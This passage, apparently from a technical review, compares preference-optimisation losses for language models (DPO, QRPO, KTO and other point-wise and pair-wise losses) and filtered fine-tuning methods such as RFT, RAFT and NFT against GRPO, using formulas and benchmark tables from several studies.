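*Apertus* also divides β by the length of the response, which improved both QRPO and DPO. As a result, a long response must rank higher than a short one before training makes it more likely. With the chosen β of 5, a 50-token response has an effective β of 0.1 and must rank above the 0.77 quantile, while a 500-token response has an effective β of 0.01 and must rank above the 0.95 quantile. Strictly, the target probabilities still sum to one only if a response's rank is independent of its length.

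For the next version of the model, the developers went back to training on pairs. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a language model judge scored responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, with the scores again averaged over the judge's probabilities. The developers then paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained with DPO. They cite evidence that the gap between the two responses matters more than the absolute quality of either. The change is weak evidence against QRPO as a loss, because the developers also replaced the data and the judge and began training on fresh samples from the current policy.

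## Do pair-wise losses beat point-wise ones when both are tuned?

Gorbatovski and colleagues changed only the loss, whereas the Apertus developers changed more than the loss when they switched from QRPO to DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same models on the same preference pairs with four pair-wise and four point-wise losses, and tuned each one. With chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, every pair-wise loss beat every point-wise one. The difference was smaller or absent in some of their other tests, and in other groups' comparisons, not every pair-wise loss beat every point-wise one.

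### Eight losses under one protocol

For the chat experiments, the researchers first ran SFT on about 208,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. They then trained that model with each loss for one pass over the 61,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The point-wise losses treated each pair as one good and one bad response.

ORPO and ASFT needed changes to fit this plan because they originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no β. (ASFT here means aligned supervised fine-tuning, which is unrelated to the anchored method of Zhu and colleagues.) The researchers moved the SFT term into a separate first stage and multiplied each score by a β. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4 per cent. In the main experiments, tuning β added another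 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

The losses use different scores. Here ρ is the log-ratio, so h is β·ρ as before, and m is a response's average log-probability per token. The response's log-odds are o = log[p/(1 − p)], where p = exp(m) is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The subscripts w and l mark the preferred and rejected responses.

| Loss | Type | Formula |
|---|---|---|
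| DPO | Pair-wise | −log σ(h_w − h_l) |
| IPO | Pair-wise | (ρ_w − ρ_l − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | Pair-wise | −log σ(β·m_w − β·m_l − γ) |
| ORPO | Pair-wise | −log σ(β·o_w − β·o_l) |
| APO-Zero | Point-wise | σ(h_l) − σ(h_w) |
| NCA | Point-wise | −log σ(h_w) − ½·log σ(−h_w) − ½·log σ(−h_l) |
| Cal-DPO | Point-wise | −log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))² |
| ASFT | Point-wise | −log σ(β·o_w) − log σ(−β·o_l) |

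The γ in SimPO is the margin by which the preferred response should lead. NCA's middle term pushes a good response's score h back down, so training stops raising h once it reaches about 0.69. Apart from a constant, APO-Zero is the KTO loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. ORPO and ASFT use the same score and differ only in that ORPO's loss subtracts one response's score from the other's, so they are well suited to a direct comparison of pair-wise and point-wise losses.

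Each loss was tuned over at least six values of β and usually four learning rates. The search was slightly narrower for some pair-wise losses, such as SimPO, which had only one learning rate with Llama 8B, so any unevenness in the chat experiments probably favoured the point-wise losses. β had to be tuned separately for each loss, because the best value for Llama 8B was 1.0 with SimPO but 0.0003 with NCA. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

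### What the comparison found

The table shows results for each loss at its best settings. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the answers. The summarisation column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary of a Reddit post to a reference summary. The mathematics column shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | Summaries, Llama 3B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
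|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 35.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 19.0 | 11.4 | 91.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 19.1 | 11.2 | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 21.5 | 10.6 | 91.6 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 20.9 | 10.7 | 90.2 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 92.6 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 91.8 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 20.8 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 87.2 | 30.8 |

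With Llama 8B, the pair-wise losses led by about five points on average on both chat benchmarks. The search chose settings by their AlpacaEval score, so the AlpacaEval column shows the best result it found for each loss. The pair-wise losses also led on ArenaHard, which the search did not use to choose settings.

There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. If the type of loss made no difference, the division into pair-wise and point-wise losses would have a 1 in 70 chance (p = 0.014) of producing the largest gap between the group averages. It produced the largest gap on all four measures at 8B, which is the strongest result this test can give. The test doesn't measure variation between training runs, and the researchers trained each configuration only once, so they also averaged the three best configurations of each loss. The lowest pair-wise average was 25.7 and the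 highest point-wise average was 22.8, so the gap doesn't depend on one lucky run.

On Mistral 7B, every pair-wise loss again beat every point-wise one, although some margins were narrow. SimPO beat Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval but by 9.6 on ArenaHard.

Results for the smaller Llama model were mixed. On chat benchmarks, the pair-wise losses led by 1.4 points on ArenaHard and 0.5 on AlpacaEval, with overlapping confidence intervals, and were level with the point-wise ones on MT-Bench. On summaries, a point-wise loss, APO-Zero, came first, but seven of the eight losses won more than 90 per cent of comparisons, which leaves little room for differences to show.

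In mathematics, where a program can check the answers without a judge, the two groups' scores overlapped at 7 billion parameters but not at 14 billion, where the average gap was about 1.5 points. That gap is small compared with the gain over SFT, which was at least 6.8 points for every loss.

The amount of SFT before preference training also affected how the losses ranked. After SFT on 3 per cent of UltraChat, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO. With more than 5 per cent, the pair-wise losses were generally ahead. All eight losses needed only about 10 per cent of the data to reach at least 95 per cent of the score they got with the full dataset.

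To check that the type of loss matters more than the choice of score, the researchers also tried two other scores in both kinds of loss. One comes from AlphaPO, which reshapes the average log-probability. The other, −β · π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), comes from a version of DPO that uses the forward KL divergence. The table shows average accuracy in mathematics for these scores and for the log-odds.

| Score | 7B, pair-wise | 7B, point-wise | 14B, pair-wise | 14B, point-wise |
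|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pair-wise version did better in every comparison, but the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The point-wise loss trains good responses to score above zero, which is impossible in those rows because the forward-KL score is always negative, as is the AlphaPO score at the settings used here. The pair-wise loss only trains the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one. Part of the gap in those two rows may therefore come from setting the threshold at zero, which a different point-wise loss could avoid.

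### The gradient on a shared offset

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the per-prompt offset. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The derivative of the pair-wise logistic loss is −0.12 for the first score and +0.12 for the second, so training raises the first and lowers the second with equal strength. For the point-wise logistic loss, the derivatives are −0.05 and +0.73, so training mostly lowers the rejected response's score, even though the two responses are already in the right order.

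| Scores | Pair-wise loss | Its derivatives | Point-wise loss | Its derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | −0.12 and +0.12 | 1.36 | −0.05 and +0.73 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | −0.12 and +0.12 | 0.63 | −0.27 and +0.27 |

The second row subtracts 2 from both scores. As in the first section's example, the shift changes only the point-wise loss, which here falls by more than half.

The sum of the derivatives measures how strongly a loss favours such a shift. Adding a small amount ε to both scores changes the loss by ε times this sum, which in the first row is 0 for the pair-wise loss and 0.68 for the point-wise one. The paper proves that the sum is zero for any loss that depends only on the difference between two scores, because each pair's two derivatives cancel. For the point-wise logistic loss, they cancel only if σ(h_w) + σ(h_l) = 1, which generally does not hold.

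The researchers argue that point-wise training uses some of a model's limited capacity to adjust the average score of each prompt, leaving less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. They say this matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty. If the task is too hard, the model cannot make that adjustment anyway. If it is easy, the model has enough capacity to do both.

However, the imbalance is much smaller at the settings that worked best. Log-ratios of 300 and 100 give scores of 3 and 1 at β = 0.01. At NCA's best β for Llama 8B, 0.0003, the same log-ratios give scores of only 0.09 and 0.03, and the derivatives of the NCA loss are −0.22 and +0.25. For APO-Zero at its best β of 0.003, they are −0.21 and +0.24, so the derivatives nearly cancel in both cases. The proof shows only that their sum is generally not zero, and a small imbalance would have to build up over many steps to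 lower a benchmark score by five points. A tiny β may even have worked best because it makes a point-wise loss act more like a pair-wise one. But DPO also worked best at β = 0.003, so the reason could instead be a weaker pull towards the reference policy.

### Testing the explanation

The researchers tested the idea on artificial data. Each of 2,000 prompts was a random number between 0 and 1 and had two responses, each represented by a quality score. They shifted each pair of scores to average zero, then added 0.9 to both scores for prompts below 0.5. The response with the higher score won.

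A model trained with a pair-wise loss only has to learn that a higher number is better, while one trained with a point-wise loss also has to learn which prompts received the bonus. A response with the number 0.45 is always the winner for a prompt without the bonus and always the loser for a prompt with it, so the model can't predict its label from the number alone.

The models were tiny networks with one hidden layer, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs. All the losses ranked responses equally well without the bonus. With the bonus, the losses overlapped at one hidden unit, the pair-wise ones were clearly ahead at three, and all converged above four. This matches the three levels of difficulty in the explanation and shows that the mechanism can produce such a gap. It doesn't show how much of the gap in language models the mechanism explains, because the researchers built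 the bonus into the data and chose its size.

In real models, the researchers measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts and how much lies between the two responses to the same prompt. For Llama 8B on UltraFeedback, the share between prompts was larger after pair-wise training than after point-wise training, as one would expect if point-wise losses remove the offsets. The results for the 3B models were mixed. This is a correlation, and the researchers leave open whether removing the offsets is itself harmful or useful.

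The explanation based on task difficulty also needs further testing. The same task should be easier for a larger model, so the gap should eventually close again as models grow. The gap grew with size in both cases with two model sizes, Llama on UltraFeedback and Qwen on mathematics. That fits a move from "hard" to "intermediate", but no experiment follows one task until it becomes "easy". The only easy task was summarisation, where the high scores could hide a difference.

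### Other head-to-head comparisons

Two large benchmarks include both kinds of loss, and neither shows a clear gap between them. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in more than 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm had three settings to tune, most of them with three values. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each of 20 preference losses, on pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. Li also ran a few of the losses on the 7B version.

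The table includes the losses most relevant to the question. GPO generalises DPO and IPO, and EXO is another pair-wise relative of DPO. The columns from Li show accuracy on GSM8K, and those from Spangher and colleagues show the win rate against the SFT model, according to a 7B judge.

| Loss | Type | Li, 1.5B | Li, 7B | Spangher and colleagues, summaries | Spangher and colleagues, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
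| DPO | Pair-wise | 49.8 | 83.9 | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | Pair-wise | 52.4 | 81.4 | 69 | 51 |
| ORPO | Pair-wise | 53.9 | – | – | – |
| SimPO | Pair-wise | 38.2 | 85.8 | – | – |
| GPO | Pair-wise | 51.0 | – | 64 | 49 |
| EXO | Pair-wise | 47.5 | – | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | Pair-wise | – | – | 48 | 52 |
| KTO | Point-wise | 50.5 | 80.2 | 57 | 59 |
| Cal-DPO | Point-wise | 52.2 | – | – | – |
| APO | Point-wise | 48.1 | – | – | – |
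| DRO | Point-wise | – | – | 61 | 58 |

In the Gemma experiments on dialogue, KTO and DRO beat every pair-wise loss except DPO, but on summaries DPO, IPO and GPO beat them both. These figures are rough because Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and they estimate that their judge was right only 70 per cent of the time. Their DPO also collected new preferences during training, so its high scores don't reflect the offline loss alone.

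Li found that no variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for 19 comparisons. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant, so the experiment could easily fail to detect a gap like the 1.5 points that Gorbatovski and colleagues found in mathematics. The repeated runs were also flawed. The training code did not pass the random seed to the component that orders the data, and twelve of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. After fixing this, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. KTO averaged 51.2, between IPO at 52.2 and DPO at 49.1.

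Li's rankings changed with model size. SimPO was the only loss significantly worse than DPO at 1.5B, but it ranked first at 7B. All three pair-wise losses beat KTO at 7B, which agrees with the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues for larger models. However, KTO was the only point-wise preference loss Li tested at 7B.

Some of these differences reflect answer format more than reasoning. The main score counted an answer only if it was in the expected format. When answers were read more flexibly, SimPO's score at 7B was 4.9 points lower and plain SFT's was 3.9 points higher, closing most of the gap between them. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods trained at 1.5B scored within 0.54 points of one another, compared with a spread of 19.3 points on GSM8K.

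In at least one case, developers compared the two kinds of loss and chose a point-wise one. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the developers of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, tried several losses on preference pairs. They kept APO-Zero, a point-wise loss, because it improved on the SFT model by 15 to 20 points on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and had the best overall results on other kinds of tasks. They tuned the learning rate and β only after choosing the loss, so the comparison of losses was less controlled than the later tuning.

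### Why the comparisons disagree

Tuning is one likely reason, since a poor β can lower scores more than the wrong type of loss. Tuning β raised ASFT's AlpacaEval score on Llama 8B by 8.3 points, while the average gap between point-wise and pair-wise losses was 5.1. On summaries, it raised ASFT's win rate from about 44 to 87 per cent. Li used β = 0.1 for every loss in the main comparison, including SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on Qwen models, the best β was 20. SimPO's collapse in Li's small models may therefore be due more to its settings than to its pair-wise form. KTO may also have suffered, because Li's learning rate was a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

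In the controlled comparison, every "good" or "bad" label came from a preference pair, so the point-wise losses were trained on relative judgments as if they were absolute. The result therefore applies to developers who already have pairs, but the comparison does not test point-wise losses on the individual ratings they were designed for.

For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face used answers from a 32-billion-parameter model as the preferred responses and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. With such a large difference in size, the preferred answer is usually good and the rejected one usually poor by any standard. Labelling each answer good or bad on its own therefore loses little information, which may be why a point-wise loss did well. SmolLM3's small size may be another reason, since the controlled comparison also found no clear gap between the two kinds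 of loss with Llama 3B.

Finally, the studies tested different point-wise losses. KTO was not among the eight, but APO-Zero is so similar that KTO would probably have scored about the same under the same protocol. KTO kept most of its lead over DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed the reference point at zero, so differences in data and tuning are more likely than the moving reference point to explain why their results favoured KTO.

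QRPO is a more serious omission. All four point-wise losses in the controlled comparison use the same zero or the same fixed targets for every prompt, while QRPO's rank-based targets already account for the offset. If point-wise losses do worse because of a misplaced offset, QRPO should do about as well as the pair-wise losses, and it did at least that well in Matrenok and colleagues' tests. But QRPO also used reward-model scores and extra reference samples, so it is unclear how much of its performance came from the better offset and how much from the extra information. Running QRPO under the protocol of Gorbatovski and colleagues, once with its usual quantiles and once with only the labels from the pairs, would help separate the two effects.

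## How much of the gap closes when the model trains on fresh samples of its own?

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with all eight losses on the same stored responses. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers more often let the model write new responses during training. Researchers usually compare SFT on the responses that pass with reinforcement learning, which also uses the ones that fail. Reinforcement learning tends to do better, but the two methods often differ in their data as well as their loss. Basic rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples once, from the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current one.

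If RFT also takes new samples at every iteration, it achieves most of reinforcement learning's improvement, between 77 and 99 per cent in two studies of mathematical reasoning. In a smaller controlled experiment with only three rounds of sampling, it stayed much further behind reinforcement learning.

### Filtering in rounds

Iterated RFT, also called expert iteration, is the idea behind ReST and ReST-EM. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a version called RAFT, which repeats three steps:

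1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A checker scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones, usually those with correct answers.
3. SFT raises the log-probability of the kept responses, and the updated model starts the next round.

STaR, the older method, restarts training from the pretrained model each round and samples only one response per problem. For difficult problems, it also gives the model the correct answer and prompts it to explain how to reach that answer.

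### How GRPO turns a rating into a comparison

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also starts by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and scoring each one separately. It then computes an advantage for every response:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the log-probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one, with a strength proportional to the size of the advantage. When developers take several training steps on one batch of samples, as they often do, GRPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. GRPO stops updating on a token once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, typically above 1.2 for a positive advantage or below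 0.8 for a negative one.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
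|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer always earns a reward of 1, but in a group of eight, the update toward it is seven times as strong when it is the only correct answer as when it is one of seven. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. An offset added to every reward for a prompt cancels, as it does in a pair-wise loss.

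The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as a response's value relative to the other responses in its group. GRPO falls between the two families because the term for one response depends on the others' rewards but does not contain their log-probabilities.

### Why the two methods can be so close

If GRPO used rewards of 1 and 0 without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation, each update would be SFT on the correct responses alone. Subtracting the mean reward adds a penalty on failures, but it does not change the average update as long as the samples come from the current policy.

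In the running example, the average change in a response's raw score is proportional to π(y|x) · (a(x,y) − 0.56), whether or not training subtracts the mean rating. This gives +0.068 for A, +0.070 for B and −0.138 for C. C's score falls even without a penalty, because most approved samples are A or B and raising their probabilities lowers C's. Dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each prompt counts.

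If RFT took a single step on each fresh batch, it would therefore follow the same path, on average, as this simple form of reinforcement learning. In practice the two differ in two ways. First, RFT usually takes many steps on each batch, so its samples soon stop representing the current policy.

The second difference is that RFT's updates are noisier. When all eight answers are correct, GRPO doesn't change the model, but RFT still raises the probability of those eight and lowers that of all others, including other correct answers. These random changes cancel on average, but they can still make the model's answers less varied, because an answer that gains probability by chance is then sampled more often and gains again.

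### Chaudhry's controlled comparison

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested whether RFT could match GRPO if both had the same prompts and checker. The model had to apply a series of operations to a range of integers. In a typical problem, it takes the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, squares them, reverses the digits of each square and finds the median. Each problem has one integer answer, so a program can check it exactly.

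Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base by changing only a small set of added weights. Before training, Chaudhry sampled eight answers per problem from the model to measure difficulty, then built three sets of training prompts. The easy set contained 100 problems that the model usually solved, and the mixed set contained about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. The curated set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model solved in one to seven of its eight attempts, which are the ones GRPO can learn from at the start.

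RFT drew 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO trained for 300 steps, sampling eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods used 19,200 samples in total. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 runs over learning rates and numbers of passes, but ran GRPO with a single recipe from earlier work. Any lead for GRPO is therefore unlikely to be due to poor tuning of RFT.

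The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Most of GRPO's improvement came from the hard problems. The untrained model solved 29 per cent of them, and the RFT models between 23 and 30 per cent. GRPO reached 41 per cent after training on easy prompts, 53 on curated ones and 58 on mixed ones. RFT had little to learn from on these problems, because only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in its mixed set were for hard prompts.

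Before training any model, Chaudhry registered a prediction that the curated prompts would let RFT close most of its gap with GRPO. But RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on them than when trained on the full mixed set. Curation made no clear difference to GRPO, which already ignores groups of responses with identical rewards. On the mixed prompts, such groups rose from just over a quarter of the total early in training to almost two-thirds at the end.

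GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. On 100 of the test problems, the untrained model answered 98 correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models did so on about 96. Two control runs showed that the choice of reward mattered. GRPO lowered accuracy to 47.7 with random rewards and to 63.7 with a reward for stating an answer in the right format.

### What three rounds of sampling recovered

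Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts to isolate the effect of fresh samples, with 64 samples per prompt in each round. The second and third rounds sampled from the model trained in the previous round. Accuracy rose from 66.9 to 70.1, which closed 3.2 points, or about 30 per cent, of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. When the models answered at temperature 1.0 instead of always choosing the most likely token, single-round RFT scored 51.2, iterated RFT 58.5 and GRPO 76.3, so iterated RFT closed about the same share of the gap.

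The share of the gap that fresh samples close is uncertain, because iterated RFT also took 18 per cent more training steps than single-round RFT, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points also have several possible causes. GRPO learned from failures and compared answers within a group, but it also refreshed its samples 300 times, used five times the learning rate and drew more samples on this prompt set.

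Answer length also complicates the comparison, because answers cut off by the length limit counted as failures, and GRPO's models wrote more and hit the limit more often. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the main test. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off between a fifth and just over half of GRPO's answers, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

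The experiment covers one artificial task, one base model and three seeds per method. Single-round RFT hardly improved on the untrained model, so the gap between RFT and GRPO is nearly as large as GRPO's whole gain. Limiting the number of samples from each easy prompt or resampling at every step might have helped RFT, but Chaudhry tested neither. He concludes only that GRPO beat this RFT recipe at this budget.

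### Filtered fine-tuning with constant resampling

Xiong and colleagues resampled at every iteration, drawing 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampling four answers to each. They tuned every method. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 23.6 to 52.3, while GRPO reached 56.3.

Most of the remaining difference came from training on slightly old samples. Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's probability ratio and its limits on that ratio to RAFT, still training only on correct answers. This version, RAFT++, reached 56.1. Adding the ratio without the limits did worse than plain RAFT. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RAFT++ scored 27.6 and GRPO 28.4.

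RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, dropped much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think the model stopped trying different lines of reasoning. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities kept the entropy up and improved the later results, even though the loss still excluded failed responses.

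These results are compatible with Chaudhry's. RAFT sampled from the current model throughout training and rarely repeated a problem, while Chaudhry's RFT made several passes over samples from at most 100 problems.

Xiong and colleagues also found that training on failed responses can do harm. On the Llama model, a simple policy-gradient method with rewards of +1 and −1 scored 24.2, below plain RAFT at 25.9. Most of the damage came from prompts for which all four sampled responses were wrong, because this method penalizes all four. Dropping those prompts gave the largest improvement, and the researchers conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring them.

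One of their tests does not fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean also reduces the update to zero when every answer is wrong, yet that change alone did not improve the training reward.

### Learning from failures alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones separately. According to Chaudhry's summary, reinforcing only correct answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct. Penalising only wrong answers often matched GRPO.

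A plain penalty can ruin a model when the bad responses are fixed, because the push against a response grows as the response becomes less likely. Fresh sampling reverses this. In the running example, the model has to produce C before training can penalise it, so the average push is multiplied by C's probability. It shrinks from 0.21 to 0.01 as that probability falls from 0.3 to 0.01.

Some wrong answers are also more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which near misses gave a much stronger signal than random wrong answers. It therefore trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and uses them as training data.

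### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Supervised learning can use failures too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of correct and wrong ones. If p is the share of correct answers to a prompt, then

π_old(y|x) = p · π⁺(y|x) + (1 − p) · π⁻(y|x)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the samples, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions of its correct and wrong answers. The density-ratio method RDRO assumes the same kind of mixture, but with one share for all prompts. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) estimates p separately for each prompt from the results of its group.

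Solving the equation for π⁻ and putting the policy in training in place of π⁺ gives a model of the wrong answers that has no parameters of its own. Fitting it to the failures by maximum likelihood trains the policy indirectly. With u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), the loss is

- correct: −log u
- wrong: −log[(1 − p·u)/(1 − p)]

The loss on a wrong answer lowers its log-probability with strength p·u/(1 − p·u). In the group with two correct answers out of eight, this strength is 0.33 at the start and 0.03 once the wrong answer is a tenth as likely as it was then. With unlimited data, NFT converges to π⁺, the same target as filtering, so the failures improve the estimate of the target but don't change the target itself.

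NFT also gives hard prompts more weight. One choice of weight is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1.73 in this group. Multiplying the starting strengths of 1 and 0.33 by this weight gives 1.73 and 0.58, the same sizes as the GRPO advantages. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods make the same update whenever the samples come from the current policy. They differ only after the policy has changed, when GRPO cuts off some updates abruptly and NFT changes their strength gradually.

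In their experiments, every method sampled from the current model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.3 with RFT, 49.5 with GRPO and 51.7 with NFT. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, reached 51.2. On Qwen2.5-32B, RFT reached 52.8, NFT 59.2 and DAPO 59.9. Entropy fell under RFT, as in Xiong and colleagues' tests, but rose under NFT and DAPO. Very strong penalties on wrong answers lowered accuracy, so the researchers capped them.

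The table shows how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning each form of filtered fine-tuning achieved. The last column is each form's gain over the untrained model divided by GRPO's gain, or by DAPO's in the rows from Chen and colleagues.

| Study | Model and filtered method | Untrained | Filtered | Reinforcement learning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 88% |
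| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 99% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT | 13.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 84% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT++ | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 95% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RFT | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.2 | 85% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, RFT | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 77% |
| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B, three rounds of RFT | 67.3 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 27% |

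Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more for larger models, which already memorise correct answers well. But their smaller model was specialised for mathematics and their larger one was not, so size is not the only difference between them.

### Prompts that the model never solves

Both RFT and GRPO need the model to solve a problem at least occasionally. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer about 92 per cent of the time, and neither method learns anything from that group. Supervised training on an expert's solution does not require the model to succeed first, and two methods from 2026 combine such solutions with fresh samples.

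*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains only on expert solutions, but multiplies each loss by one minus the model's current pass rate on that problem. It estimates the pass rate from two fresh samples per problem, so the weight is 0, 0.5 or 1. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, plain SFT lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.4 to 52.2, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4 and GRPO raised it to 59.4. With the 0.6B model, the weights made no difference on this test, and GRPO led by 12 points. Knowing which problems the model still fails is therefore useful, but it provides only part of the benefit GRPO gets from its samples.

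*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines an expert's solution, three from a stronger model and four from the model in training into one group, then computes advantages as GRPO does. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 60.7 with SFT, 66.0 with GRPO and 70.5 with GFT. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, SFT did best at 46.5. GFT reached 44.8, and GRPO reached 43.4, less than a point above the model's starting score.

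### Why should fresh samples help at all?

When a checker marks new answers, each mark adds information. With human preferences, it is harder to see why new samples would help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for a fixed set of comparisons. Developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly, as DPO does, or fit a reward model to them and use it to score new samples from the policy. The second method adds no human judgements, and processing the comparisons cannot create information they don't contain.

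Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring functions. This condition roughly holds in practice, since developers often build both from the same network, yet training on fresh samples usually works better.

One experiment compared offline and online training on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models and DPO in both cases so that only the data differed. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair. This worked better than training on the original pairs, and it also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO. Both versions used a pair-wise loss, so the benefit of fresh samples is separate from the choice between point-wise and pair-wise losses.

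Several explanations for the gap failed. A second pass over the original data did not close it, so the number of training steps was not the reason. Nearly tripling the online data by adding new prompts barely helped, although it should have if extra samples simply made optimisation easier. Tajwar and colleagues had argued that online training helps when the best responses lie outside the preference data. That would require reward models to judge unfamiliar responses better than policies do, but Swamy and colleagues found that their reward models were already more accurate than the policies on familiar ones.

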